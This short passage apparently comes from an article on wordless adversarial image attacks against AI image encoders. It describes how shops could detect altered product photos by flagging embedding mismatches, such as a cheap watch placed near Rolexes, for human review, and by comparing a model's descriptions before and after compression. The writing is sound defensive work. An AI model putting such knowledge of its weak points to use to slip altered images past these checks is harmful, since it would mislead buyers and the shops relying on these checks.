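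Companies that store pictures can look for computed changes more easily than anyone searching the web. A shop could check whether an image encoder places a product photo close to the wrong kind of object, such as a cheap watch close to Rolexes, and have a person look at the mismatches. It could also compare a model's description of each photo before and after heavy compression, since some altered photos lose their effect when compressed. Neither check would catch everything, and honest sellers post misleading photos too, but either could find an attack that contains no words.
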